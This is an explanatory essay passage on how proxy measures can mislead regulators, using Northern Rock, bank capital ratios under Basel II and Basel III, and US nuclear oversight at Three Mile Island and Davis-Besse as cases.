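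Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, is a clearer case, because the reported risk of its loans changed almost overnight. Its assets had grown by about 23% a year for nine years. Property Week, citing The Times, reported that the bank had declared a capital ratio of 9.74% at the end of March 2007, above the international minimum of 8%. The same article says that the bank had breached capital rules around then without telling its shareholders. Presumably its supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had set it a requirement higher than 8%, as national authorities were free to do.

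On 29 June 2007 the FSA approved Northern Rock's internal models. The bank's half-year report, which the blog post *Northern Rock* (2007) quotes at length, gives its risk-weighted assets on the same date under both sets of rules. The minimums in this table follow from those figures and from the bank's total assets of £113.5 billion:

| | 1988 rules | Basel II |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets | £33.9 billion | £18.9 billion |
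| Capital needed at 8% | £2.7 billion | £1.5 billion |
| Capital needed, as a share of total assets | 2.4% | 1.3% |

The loans and borrowers were the same in both columns. The average weight on the bank's mortgages had fallen from 50% to about 15%. The formula gives a weight close to that for a default probability of 0.5% and a loss given default of 20%, though the bank's actual estimates may have been different. A capital ratio of 10% under the old rules would have been about 18% under the new ones, before any adjustment to what counted as capital. The FSA could still demand more than the minimum, but Northern Rock expected to have surplus capital for the next three to four years.

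Northern Rock planned to return some of this capital to its shareholders. On 25 July it raised its interim dividend by 30%, and it expected to be able to return up to £300–400 million in capital. The Irish Times' *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%* reported a planned share buyback and a warning that rising funding costs would slow profit growth. Seven weeks later the bank needed an emergency loan from the Bank of England.

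Shin (2009), in *Reflections on Northern Rock*, calculates that the bank's assets in June 2007 were 58 times its common equity, the ordinary shareholders' stake. A 1.7% fall in the value of those assets would have wiped out that stake. The ratio had been about 23 in 1998. The increase was harder to see in Northern Rock's accounts because, from 2005, the bank counted about £1 billion of subordinated debt and similar notes as equity. It had issued them in 2001, so reclassifying them brought in no new money.

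There was some basis for giving Northern Rock's mortgages a low risk weight. The bank had almost no subprime loans, and its managers said its arrears rate was less than half the industry average. But about a third of its lending was less than two years old. New borrowers have had little time to fall behind, so rapid growth can make any lender's loans look safer than they are.

### What the ratio never measured

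Even an accurate capital ratio would not have shown the immediate cause of Northern Rock's failure, which was a loss of funding. By mid-2007 only 23% of the bank's funding came from ordinary savers. Much of the rest came from financial markets, including £26.7 billion of what Shin calls wholesale funding, a good part of which was due within a year. When those markets froze on 9 August, lenders stopped renewing their loans. The bank also could not sell about £5 billion of mortgage-backed securities it had planned to issue in September.

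Northern Rock could not use its capital to repay these lenders, because it had lent the money to homeowners on mortgages lasting decades. It told the FSA about the problem on 13 August. On 11 September its auditors warned the FSA that the bank might not be able to continue as a going concern, according to the judgment in *Northern Rock Applicants v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury*.

Customers queued outside branches only after learning that the Bank of England was lending to Northern Rock. Over a few days, savers withdrew just over £4.6 billion (National Audit Office, 2009). The government stopped the run by guaranteeing deposits, and its guarantees eventually covered up to £51 billion of the bank's debts.

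The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* blamed Northern Rock's directors first, for a "reckless business model" that relied too heavily on wholesale funding. It also found that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty. Britain had a rule about liquidity, meaning a bank's ability to pay what it owes on time. The rule was meant to get a bank through the first week of a crisis, and Northern Rock lasted five weeks after the markets froze.

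In the month that Northern Rock announced its higher dividend, the FSA told the bank it was unhappy with its stress tests, according to the regulator's chief executive, Hector Sants. The economist Willem Buiter argued that the FSA thought more about capital and solvency than about liquidity. If so, displacement affected the regulator as well as the bank, because the FSA paid most attention to the risk it had a well-developed measure for.

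Bear Stearns, a US investment bank, failed in much the same way in March 2008. Morris and Shin (2008), in *Financial Regulation in a System Context*, point out that it met its capital requirements when its lenders withdrew their money. They argue that risk weights measure how risky an asset is for the bank that holds it, but not how much other institutions depend on that asset. For example, the 1988 rules gave a short-term loan from one bank to another a weight of only 20%. That may be about right for the lender, which can soon ask for its money back, but the loan is dangerous for the borrower for the same reason.

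Shin connects this problem with the thin capital cushion that the ratio had concealed. Lenders to a financial firm want its owners to have enough of their own money at stake, and they want more when markets look risky. In normal times an investor could borrow $98 against $100 of top-rated mortgage securities, but by March 2008 it could borrow only $80. Each dollar of the investor's own money could therefore support at most $5 of securities, down from $50. Northern Rock did not borrow in quite this way, but its assets were 58 times its common equity, so it had very little room to satisfy lenders who wanted a bigger stake from its owners.

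More capital might have persuaded some of those lenders to stay, but it could not have replaced their funding if they had all left. Northern Rock lost about £15 billion of wholesale funding in the second half of 2007, nearly eight times its common equity in June. The US mortgage lender Countrywide had paid banks for the right to borrow in an emergency, and drew $11.5 billion from them that August. Northern Rock had arranged much less emergency borrowing of this kind, and arranging more would not have raised its capital ratio.

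## Did simpler capital ratios predict bank failure better?

Northern Rock looked fragile by one simple measure before it failed, because its common equity was less than 2% of its assets. Several studies have tested whether the leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, would have predicted bank failures more generally. It did better than the risk-weighted ratio among large international banks in the 2007–10 crisis. The risk-weighted ratio did as well or better among small US banks, and over periods longer than two years. Each ratio seems to predict failure less well once regulators enforce it, so a good record from before then, or from calm years, is weak evidence about the next crisis.

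### Before regulators enforced the weights

In *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure*, Estrella, Park and Peristiani (2000) ranked US banks between 1989 and 1993 by leverage ratio and by weighted ratio at the end of one year, then checked which ones failed during the next. Both ratios had Tier 1 capital (mostly shareholders' money) as the numerator, so only the denominators differed. The lowest 5% by leverage ratio included 577 of the 628 failures, and the lowest 5% by weighted ratio included 576.

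Predicting failure within a year is a fairly easy test, because a bank that close to failure has usually lost much of its capital already. For failures between one and two years away, the 5% of banks with the lowest risk-weighted ratios included 71% of those that failed, and the 5% with the lowest leverage ratios included 66%. The risk-weighted ratio was also the better predictor over periods of up to six years. Estrella and colleagues suggest that differences in risk take time to show. For example, a loan that will probably default within three years is still unlikely to default next month.

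But banks had had little time to adapt to the risk weights. US regulators began to apply them only after 1990, and the researchers had to estimate the weighted ratios for 1988 to 1990. Banks had been managing their unweighted ratios for years, because the US had enforced minimums for them since 1981. This may have made the risk-weighted ratio look like a better predictor by comparison.

### Large banks in the 2007–10 crisis

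The result was different for the world's largest banks two decades later. In *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, Haldane and Madouros (2012) looked at about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later failed or needed government intervention. These 37 banks' weighted ratios were not significantly different from the survivors', but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average. With both ratios in one regression, only the leverage ratio was significant.

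In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021) extended the same research to 116 banks, 42 of which failed. The two results are therefore not independent. For each measure, they found the cutoff that best separated failures from survivors. Flagging banks with a leverage ratio below about 4.15% would have caught 74% of the failures and wrongly flagged 35% of the survivors, a gap of 39 percentage points. The best cutoff for the weighted ratio gave a gap of only about 22 points. They chose both cutoffs with hindsight, so both would probably do worse in a new crisis.

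UBS's leverage ratio of 1.7% was low enough to flag it easily. Wachovia, a US bank with heavy exposure to subprime mortgages, had a ratio of 5.6% and would have passed. Total wholesale funding distinguished banks that failed from those that survived about as well as the leverage ratio did, which is consistent with what happened to Northern Rock.

Aikman and colleagues note that the figures for 2005 and 2006 were still calculated under the 1988 rules, so internal models for loans cannot explain the weighted ratio's poor performance. The broad categories in those rules may simply not have reflected which assets were dangerous.

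Haldane and Madouros found the opposite when they repeated their test on smaller banks, using a sample of about 8,500 insured US banks, 442 of which failed. The weighted ratio was a significant predictor of failure, and the leverage ratio was not. They suggest that risk weights may suit simple banks better, or that the US leverage requirement may have pushed banks into riskier assets, a change that only the weighted ratio would reflect.

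Yang (2016), in *Predicting bank failures*, splits 417 US failures from 2008 to 2012 by bank size. The model uses accounts from a year before each failure and controls for loan quality, earnings, funding and the local economy. Among the largest 10% of banks, adding the leverage ratio to a model that already had the weighted ratio improved it significantly, but adding the weighted ratio to a model that had the leverage ratio did not improve it. Among smaller banks, the weighted ratio was more useful. All of these banks faced the same kind of leverage requirement, so size itself seems to matter.

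Yang suggests that large banks' internal models might have hidden their risks. That seems unlikely for most of this sample, because US regulators did not allow such models for loans until after 2008, and then required them only of the very largest banks. Hardly any of the 100 largest US banks failed in this period, because the government rescued them and the study does not count rescues as failures. Most of the failed banks that the study classes as "large" were well below the size at which the models became compulsory.

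Some analysts favour the weighted ratio for large banks too. The consultancy McKinsey found that tangible common equity, a narrow measure of shareholders' money, predicted distress best when measured as a share of risk-weighted assets. American Banker's *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change*, an opinion piece from the banking industry, also argues that the leverage ratio predicted failures poorly. The piece may be right, but it favours a lower leverage requirement, so its test deserves the same scrutiny as a drug company's trial of its own drug.

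The choice of numerator may explain part of the disagreement. Haldane and Madouros found that narrow measures of capital predicted failure better than broad ones, whichever measure of assets they divided by. In their sample, the market value of a bank's equity predicted failure better still. But in Mariathasan and Merrouche's sample, the banks that later failed looked better capitalised by market value than the survivors, perhaps because investors expected governments to rescue them.

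### An honest model can still be too optimistic

Aikman and colleagues simulated how much a bank's model can underestimate risk when it is fitted to calm years, even if the bank is not trying to understate that risk. They took corporate default rates from 1920 to 2011, cut them into overlapping ten-year blocks and randomly recombined the blocks into long artificial histories. In each history, a bank estimated its default risk from the previous five years, the minimum that Basel II allowed, and used the official formula to set its capital.

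The formula should leave a bank short of capital in one year out of a thousand, but in the simulation this happened about ten times as often. After a few quiet years, the last wave of defaults dropped out of the data, required capital fell, and the next wave left the bank short of capital. The fixed weights of the 1988 rules never left the bank short across its whole loan portfolio, but they required about 50% more capital on average. For a fairer comparison, the researchers scaled down Basel II's standard weights until they required the same average capital as the model, and the standard weights still did better.

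The bank needed about 20 years of data to reach the intended failure rate, and that holds only if the next 20 years resemble the last. A longer history can also make a model slow to adjust when the economy changes. The model did have an advantage for the riskiest loans, where it required two to three times as much capital as the simpler rules.

Haldane and Madouros fitted a model with five indicators of a bank's health to random samples of 100 US banks, then tested how well it predicted failures among other banks. It did worse than every model that used only one of the indicators. Even when fitted to samples of 1,000 banks, it predicted failure less accurately than a single measure of liquidity. Complex models are more likely to fit chance variation in the data, and large banks were estimating thousands of risk parameters from at most 20 to 30 years of loan data.

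### Did banks manipulate the weights?

Mariathasan and Merrouche make the most detailed case that they did. Their sample has 589 banks in 16 countries, and between 2007 and 2010 governments or courts had to deal with 178 of them through recapitalisation, nationalisation, forced merger or bankruptcy. They ask whether a bank's leverage ratio and its average risk weight (its risk-weighted assets divided by its total assets) predicted which banks these would be. The answer depends on the year of the data and on when the country adopted Basel II:

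| | Useful predictors at end of 2005 | Useful predictors at end of 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Early adopters of Basel II | Average risk weight | Leverage ratio |
| Late adopters (US, Japan, South Korea) | Both | Both |

They treat 2005 as a year when few people expected a crisis and 2006 as a year when the danger was becoming visible. In their view, risk weights are informative in normal times, but weak banks that can adjust them do so when they most need to look safe, so the weights stop being informative just as regulators come to depend on them.

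A less sinister possible explanation is that the 2006 data are a year closer to the failures. Estrella and colleagues had found that the leverage ratio predicted failure relatively better over short horizons, even in a period when banks had no internal models for loans. The late adopters count against this explanation, because their risk weights remained useful in 2006. But those three countries differed from the rest in many other ways, including how the crisis reached them.

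Mariathasan and Merrouche also try to separate manipulation from real changes in risk. Among the listed banks that later got into trouble, the average risk weight fell by 10 to 15 percentage points during 2004, from about 80%, while it stayed near 60% at the others. If the troubled banks had become safer, their loan books should have changed. They did move somewhat from mortgages into government securities, but not enough to explain the fall. The rest presumably came from how the banks calculated the weights, although the asset categories are broad and a bank could have changed its holdings a lot within one.

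The pattern was strongest at banks with below-average capital, which had the most to gain from looking safer, and at banks with few competitors to scrutinise them. Troubled banks also paid out a larger share of their profits as dividends just before the crisis peaked, as Northern Rock planned to. However, the pattern appeared among smaller banks and not among those with more than $50 billion of assets, the opposite of what one would expect given that large banks were more likely to use internal models. Mariathasan and Merrouche reply that small banks had a greater need to signal stability, which may be true.

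A bigger problem is that risk weights fell most sharply in 2004, about three years before most countries put Basel II into force. If banks were already managing their weights by then, they must have mostly used methods other than internal models for loans. But weights also fell in the year before each country's implementation date and stayed lower afterwards, which fits the suspicion about models better.

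In 2009 the FSA had several banks assess the same loans, which removed real differences in risk from the comparison. Mariathasan and Merrouche report that the banks' models still produced a wide range of capital requirements. This shows how much discretion the models allowed, but not whether banks used it to their own advantage.

The best evidence that simpler ratios predicted failure better comes from Germany. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses data on individual loans to compare the risk that banks reported with what borrowers later did. Supervisors approved internal models one portfolio at a time, so some loans moved to the new system before others. This allows a comparison between loans under the old and new systems that were made in the same economy at the same time.

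Banks reported a lower probability of default for portfolios with approved models than for those still awaiting approval, but Behn and colleagues found that the approved portfolios had higher actual default rates and higher losses. In an early version of the study, the gap between predicted and actual default rates was 0.5 to 1 percentage points. In the earlier mortgage example, cutting the default estimate by just half a percentage point lowered required capital by more than a third.

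Honest forecasting errors could explain some of this gap, but they would not easily explain why Behn and colleagues found more underreporting at the banks that gained more from it. This seems to be the strongest evidence in the literature that banks used their models strategically, because it comes from comparing predictions directly with outcomes rather than inferring manipulation from which banks failed.

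### What happens when the leverage ratio becomes the target

Estrella and colleagues predicted in 2000 that a bank struggling to meet a leverage requirement would get rid of safe assets such as government bonds, which are easy to sell. This can happen under Basel III, the international agreement that followed the crisis. It requires Tier 1 capital of at least 6% of risk-weighted assets and at least 3% of total exposures. Ignoring the extra buffers, the leverage rule is stricter for any bank with an average risk weight below 50%.

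A bank with 100 of assets and an average risk weight of 40% needs 2.4 of capital under the risk-weighted rule and 3 under the leverage rule, so it must hold 3. If it swaps 10 of government bonds with a weight of zero for 10 of company loans with a weight of 100%, its average weight rises to 50%. It now takes more risk and earns more interest, but it still needs only 3 of capital.

Banks do seem to respond this way, though modestly. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2018), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, estimate that banks constrained by the leverage ratio raised their risk-weighted assets by about 1.5 to 2.5% of total assets. They conclude that the extra capital more than offsets the extra risk, so these banks should become less likely to fail.

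Even this increase may overstate the change in behaviour, because the study measures risk by the weights that banks report. The bank in the example gains nothing by reporting a weight of 30% when the true figure is 40%, since it needs 3 of capital either way. Mariathasan and Merrouche discuss a 2008 model by Juerg Blum in which a leverage requirement leads banks to report their risks more truthfully. Some of the rise in reported risk could therefore come from more truthful reporting.

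The US results also suggest that a leverage requirement makes the leverage ratio less informative. Aikman and colleagues studied large banks and found that the ratio predicted failure less well for US banks, which already had to meet a minimum, than for most of the other banks. The difference cannot be due to small banks being simpler, because all the banks in the sample were large. But the sample included few US banks, and they differed from foreign banks in other ways, including their accounting rules.

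The old US ratio also counted only assets on the balance sheet, so it missed banks' guarantees to conduits. A simpler rule is harder to manipulate in one way, because banks have no risk estimates to adjust, but it can leave out more of their exposures.

### Why regulators kept both

The Basel Committee added the leverage ratio as a backstop in case the risk weights were wrong, and kept the weights to discourage banks from moving into riskier assets. It also counted derivatives and many off-balance-sheet promises as exposures.

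In 2017 the Committee also agreed on a floor for internal models, under which a bank's risk-weighted assets can be no lower than 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights give 60 and the bank's own model gives 25, the bank must use 43.5. Aikman and colleagues report that Sweden and Norway had already set minimum mortgage weights of 25% and 35%, in response to some European banks' models producing weights as low as 5%.

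Their simulation supports the general idea. When they kept the bank's estimate of default risk at or above half the historical average, the bank always had enough capital for every class of loan except the riskiest, and it generally needed less capital than under the standard weights. The model could still respond to differences between borrowers, but a few good years could no longer reduce the capital requirement to almost nothing.

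Countries have been slow to apply the international floor. The European Union set it at 50% in 2025, raised it to 55% in 2026 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030. The UK chose to start in 2027. After the crisis, the US was stricter with its largest banks, which had to calculate their requirements with both the standard weights and their own models and meet the higher of the two.

The US also set its leverage requirement well above the international minimum, at 5% for the largest banking groups and 6% for their main banking subsidiaries. American Banker complained that the rule was binding for some banks and close enough to binding for many others to affect their plans. In November 2025 US regulators agreed to lower the requirement starting in April 2026, partly because it discouraged banks from holding and trading US government bonds. The groups now need 3% plus half of a surcharge based on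 their importance to the financial system, and the requirement for their subsidiaries is capped at 4%. Banks now have less reason to give up safe assets, but their safety depends more on the risk weights being right.

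## How could nuclear plants comply with the rules and still be unsafe?

Hundreds of US banks failed in the years after 2007, so researchers could check which capital ratios had predicted the failures. Severe nuclear accidents are too rare for such a check. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore judged plants mainly by whether they complied with its rules. In 1979, a fully licensed plant at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, suffered a partial meltdown. The industry then began sending its own experts to review plants, and in 2000 the NRC introduced colour-coded performance indicators. Neither measure prevented the corrosion that workers found in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid.

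### How plants got their licences before 1979

In the 1970s, a company needed a permit to build a nuclear plant and then a licence to operate it. *Three Mile Island* (Rogovin and Frampton, 1980), a report that the NRC commissioned from an outside law firm, describes the process. The company first submitted a preliminary safety analysis. The NRC's staff reviewed it, a committee of independent experts wrote a letter of advice, and a three-member board held a public hearing. After building the plant, the company submitted a final safety analysis, and the NRC held a second hearing only if someone asked for one.

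These analyses had to cover a list of *design basis accidents*, hypothetical accidents, such as the sudden break of a main cooling pipe, that the plant's safety equipment had to be able to control. The overall test was whether there was "reasonable assurance" that the plant would pose no "undue risk" to the public, but neither the law nor the NRC's regulations defined those terms.

Rogovin and Frampton found that the staff settled almost every safety question itself, though the committee and the board were supposed to check its conclusions. The committee's members worked part-time and depended on the staff for their information. The board mostly ruled on objections from members of the public, who had far fewer resources than the company and almost always lost.

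The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) points out that the company did not need a complete design until the second stage of licensing. By then it had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, which could also make the NRC reluctant to order major changes.

Once a plant was running, NRC inspectors checked whether it complied with its licence, often by reviewing paperwork. Shortly before the accident at Three Mile Island, the principal inspector for the plant's second reactor completed an inspection by reading the company's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment.

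A month before the accident, the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, told a House subcommittee that plants built and run according to the NRC's requirements "present no undue risk to the public". He admitted that the regulations were imperfect, but cited about 440 reactor-years of operation without an accident that had significantly affected public health.

Hendrie acknowledged that this was far too little experience to prove that large accidents were unlikely. Even if every reactor had a 1 in 150 chance of a serious accident each year, there would be about a 5% chance of no serious accident in 440 reactor-years. With the roughly 70 reactors the US had at the time, that risk would mean a serious accident about every two years. The clean record could not rule out a risk much higher than anyone would have accepted, so the case for safety rested mostly on the rules.

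### The two valves at Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a fault in the plant's cooling equipment caused the reactor to shut down. A relief valve opened to release excess pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A gauge seemed to show that the system had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing it. For more than two hours they did not recognise that they were losing coolant, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped. Several studies found a negligible effect on people's physical health, according to GAO's *The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History*. (The GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

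The operators could have stopped the leak by closing a second valve, called a block valve, on the same pipe as the relief valve. The NRC had given little attention to either valve because it concentrated on equipment labeled "safety-related". Other equipment needed no licensing review or backup, and inspectors ordinarily ignored it. The Kemeny Commission found that each valve lacked the label because the other was on the same pipe.

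Suppose the relief valve sticks open once in every 100 times it opens, and the block valve fails to close once in every 100 attempts. If the two failures are independent, a leak continues only once in every 10,000 times the relief valve opens, so neither valve seems critical. But this calculation assumes that someone always tries to close the block valve. If the operators miss the leak half the time, it continues about once in every 200 openings. At Three Mile Island, the block valve worked as soon as someone closed it.

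The Kemeny Commission concluded that these labels had led the industry to "merely comply" with the regulations and to treat compliance as safety. This is metric displacement, and as in Merton's example of the citizenship officials, it required no cheating. The industry had a habit of not examining anything outside the labeled category.

Some direct evidence supports this broad claim. In 1975 the NRC considered requiring more instruments to help operators diagnose accidents. An industry group opposed the idea, partly because the instruments would cover accidents more severe than plants had to be designed to withstand. During the accident, the control room could not display the full range of core temperatures, which added to the confusion.

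NRC staff could similarly label a safety problem "generic" if it affected several plants, and then license each plant without solving it. In 1976 the expert committee recommended evaluating various other accidents, including unlikely ones, before Three Mile Island's second reactor began commercial operation. The staff classified this as a generic issue, and the NRC licensed the reactor two years later with the issue still open.

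### Large breaks, small leaks and the operators

Regulators and the industry had studied in great detail what they considered the worst possible equipment failure, the break of a huge cooling pipe. They assumed that a plant that could survive this could survive anything smaller. But the Kemeny Commission explains that a large break happens so quickly that automatic equipment has to deal with it, while a small leak can develop slowly and leave much more to the operators. Combinations of small failures are also much more common than huge breaks, yet applicants did not have to analyse what would happen if two components failed independently.

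The standard for operators had the same gap. Training at Three Mile Island met the NRC's requirements, and candidates from the plant scored above the national average on the agency's licensing exams. But the simulator they practised on could not reproduce the rising water level and falling pressure that together confused them on the morning of the accident. Even an exam that accurately tests what a course covered can be a poor guide to how someone will handle an accident the course left out.

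A similar event had already occurred in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. A relief valve stuck open and the operators interrupted the emergency cooling, but there was no serious damage. An NRC publication filed the incident under "valve malfunction" and did not mention what the operators had done. One inspector spent about five months trying to get colleagues to take the operators' mistake seriously, then went directly to two of the NRC's commissioners, meeting them a week before the accident at Three Mile Island.

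The NRC's inspection office blamed the Three Mile Island accident on a failure to comply, concluding that it would not have happened if the operators had followed their loss-of-coolant procedures. This seems true but not very useful, because the operators did not know they were losing coolant and so did not think those procedures applied. The Kemeny Commission also found the procedures inconsistent and misleading.

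The GAO found the investigations of the accident generally consistent, but Rogovin and Frampton complicate the Kemeny Commission's account of an industry preoccupied with a mass of narrow rules. They describe a regulator whose staff had enormous discretion that almost nobody reviewed. In their view, the staff relied on "rules of thumb" that seemed largely subjective and usually gave no reason for thinking that a given level of risk was acceptable.

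Both accounts can be right because the rules covered certain equipment in great detail, but neither Congress nor the NRC had decided how safe a plant had to be. The staff could determine whether a plant met the detailed rules but not whether it was safe enough, so they used compliance as a substitute for safety.

Rogovin and Frampton thought the NRC should have used probabilistic risk assessment more. This method traces the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and estimates how likely each is. A large government study had tried it in 1975 and found that small leaks contributed more to the risk than large breaks. An outside review in 1978 criticised the study's overall risk figures but endorsed its methods. The NRC then issued a mainly negative statement about the study, and NRC staff had hardly used the methods by the time of the accident.

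### Peer review and coloured indicators

The Kemeny Commission wanted strict government standards but argued that meeting them would never guarantee safety. It recommended that the industry also set and enforce its own "standards of excellence" and suggested that the newly created Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could do this.

INPO sends teams that include staff from other plants to watch operators and managers at work, and it compares what they see with the industry's best practice. It keeps its grades confidential, but the heads of other nuclear companies learn them, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. Experienced reviewers can notice a badly run plant that has broken no rule, and companies have a reason to judge one another strictly because an accident at one plant could close the rest. The main drawback is that the public cannot check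 INPO's grades.

From 1980, NRC managers also made broader judgments, periodically grading each plant in areas such as operations and maintenance, but plant owners and other critics complained that the grades were subjective and inconsistent. In 2000 the NRC replaced the grades with the Reactor Oversight Process, which relies on inspections and on performance indicators that plants report every quarter.

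Fixed thresholds determine each indicator's colour. Green means the plant needs only the standard inspections, while white, yellow and red bring increasingly close attention. One indicator counts unplanned rapid shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, or nearly ten months, and turns white above three. Another compares coolant leakage with the limit in the plant's licence and stays green up to half that limit. Inspectors' findings also get a colour, based on how much each problem adds to the risk of an accident.

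This made the NRC's decisions more predictable and gave outsiders something to check. The colours also determine how closely the NRC looks at a plant. This sends inspectors where they are most useful if the indicators are accurate, but if a plant is deteriorating in a way the indicators miss, its green scores make the problem less likely to be found.

### The hole in the reactor lid

In early March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, when the nozzle tipped to one side. They investigated and found a cavity in the lid beside it. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002), the cavity covered 20 to 30 square inches and went through 6.63 inches of steel. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*,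 a summary of that report, describes the discovery as a matter of chance.

Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was still holding back the cooling water. The lining wasn't designed to do this, and it had begun to bulge and crack. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since Three Mile Island. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

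The cause was boric acid, which plants of this type dissolve in their cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. Water had leaked through cracks in the nozzle and corroded the steel. The corrosion probably took several years, so it may well have begun before the coloured indicators existed. Neither the indicators nor the older grades gave any warning, and the NRC consistently rated the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, a "good performer". The GAO found that this reputation led to fewer inspections and fewer questions.

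A leakage indicator could easily have missed the problem. The NRC's task force cites tests in which boric acid corroded steel at about four inches a year. Leaks far below the limit in a typical licence, and too small for a plant's equipment to measure directly, could cause this. At that rate, a leak could eat through the reactor lid in about 20 months, but Davis-Besse stopped to refuel only every two years. The permitted leak rate was a sensible proxy for large leaks, but it couldn't show whether a small leak was corroding the lid.

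In 1993, industry groups predicted that staff doing routine inspections would spot acid deposits well before a leak did serious damage. The NRC agreed without checking how well plants carried out those inspections.

### What people at the plant knew

The plant showed many signs of trouble that no indicator recorded. Boric acid was clogging air coolers and the filters of radiation monitors, and rust-coloured deposits had built up on the lid. In 1998, acid had completely dissolved one nut on a valve at the plant and most of a second. One lesson from that episode was that red or brown deposits could mean serious corrosion. Staff training covered this lesson and included it in the test, but some of those who took the course still didn't understand it.

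During the 2000 refuelling outage, workers started to clean the reactor lid, but someone removed the equipment after a day without consulting the engineer in charge. Some managers knew that deposits remained. The plant's quality assurance team nevertheless praised the "aggressive cleaning" and wrote that engineers had made sure the job was thorough. The team had reviewed the paperwork but had not looked at the lid, the cleaning or the videotapes.

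The plant's managers gave much more attention to the clogged coolers, which interfered with running the plant, than to finding the leak. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of divided effort would predict something like this, but budget and staff cuts offer a simpler explanation. Between 1991 and 2001, the plant's engineering budget fell by almost 60% after inflation and its engineering staff shrank from 218 to 123. The task force thought that heavy workloads contributed to the poor inspections, but did not examine the effect of the cuts in much detail.

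Peer review would have been more likely than a leak-rate indicator to reveal all this. Some outside reviewers noted the plant's long history of leaks and the corroded nuts but did not connect them. NRC inspectors also knew of several symptoms without realising what they could mean. The task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the NRC had failed to combine the information it already had.

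### The decision to delay the shutdown

The NRC still had a chance to order an earlier inspection. After another plant found severe cracks in its nozzles in early 2001, the NRC asked the plants at greatest risk to inspect theirs by 31 December. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it already planned to shut its reactor down for refuelling. By the end of November 2001, every other plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer had found cracked nozzles.

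The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, then compromised with FirstEnergy on a shutdown date of 16 February. The GAO could not tell whether this decision was reasonable. The NRC had no guidance for shutdown decisions, so it used its guidance for changes to a plant's licence, which it did not always follow. It first found that the plant failed several of the safety tests in that guidance, and the record does not show whether the plant later passed them. The NRC took more than a year to explain its decision.

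The NRC also had an estimate of the risk, which the GAO's consultants considered too low and so uncertain that its value was doubtful. Even this estimate was higher than the NRC generally accepted. A better estimate would not have helped much if the NRC was willing to approve the delay anyway.

The extra wait was about seven weeks, short compared with the years the corrosion probably took, and the lining held. But nobody at the NRC knew the lid had a hole in it, so the good result is weak evidence that the decision was sound.

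The NRC (2004) objected that a draft of the GAO's report gave an unbalanced account of the NRC's actions, but accepted that a lot needed to change. NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that senior managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations. The NRC required more thorough inspections of reactor lids and trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion before it let the plant restart in March 2004.

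The GAO thought these changes made another badly corroded lid unlikely. It was more worried about future problems of other kinds, because the NRC still had no good way to detect early signs that a plant's management was getting worse. The GAO recommended that the NRC develop a way to do this and write guidance for shutdown decisions, but the NRC rejected both recommendations.

### Did rules and indicators make plants safer?

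US plants seem to have become much safer after 1979. Around 1980, a typical reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the early 2000s it had fewer than one. The number of events the NRC classed as significant also fell steeply. The plants' average output rose from less than 60% of their capacity to about 90%, so they did not get these results by running less.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement was due to rules or indicators, because plants also got better simulators and control rooms, INPO began its reviews, and operators gained experience. Much of the improvement came before the NRC introduced its coloured indicators in 2000, so they can't have caused that part, although the industry was already tracking some of the same numbers.

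Counts of shutdowns and significant events are proxies for safety. A plant with few shutdowns probably has reliable equipment and careful operators, but Davis-Besse kept running while its reactor's lid corroded. An operator who knows that a manual shutdown will count against the plant may also hesitate before ordering one.

The accident record is more encouraging. No US commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, in more than 4,000 reactor-years. If each reactor still had a 1 in 150 chance of melting down each year, this record would be practically impossible. Even if the chance were 1 in 1,300, a record this good would have only about a 5% probability. But the record is too short to show that the risk is as low as 1 in 10,000, and the 2002 near miss at Davis-Besse counts as a success because the reactor did not melt down.

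Giving regulators more discretion would not obviously have worked better. Before 1979 the NRC's staff had wide discretion and used it to license plants with unresolved safety questions. A firm deadline would have closed Davis-Besse in December 2001, but the NRC used its judgment to let the plant run into February 2002. The inspector who tried to raise the alarm about the 1977 incident showed good judgment, but no NRC procedure required anyone to act on the warning.

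US nuclear oversight is changing again. Executive Order 14300, signed by President Trump in May 2025, gave the NRC 18 months to finish rewriting its regulations. It also required the agency to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. During a lapse in federal funding, the NRC stopped its normal operations but continued this work, according to a notice on the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

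Simpler rules could well improve safety. The Kemeny Commission thought the regulations in force in 1979 were so long and complex that the effort of complying with them had become a hazard. Cutting inspections at plants with good scores would be riskier, because Davis-Besse had good scores and needed more inspection than it got.

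## How have regulators decided that a closed reactor may restart?

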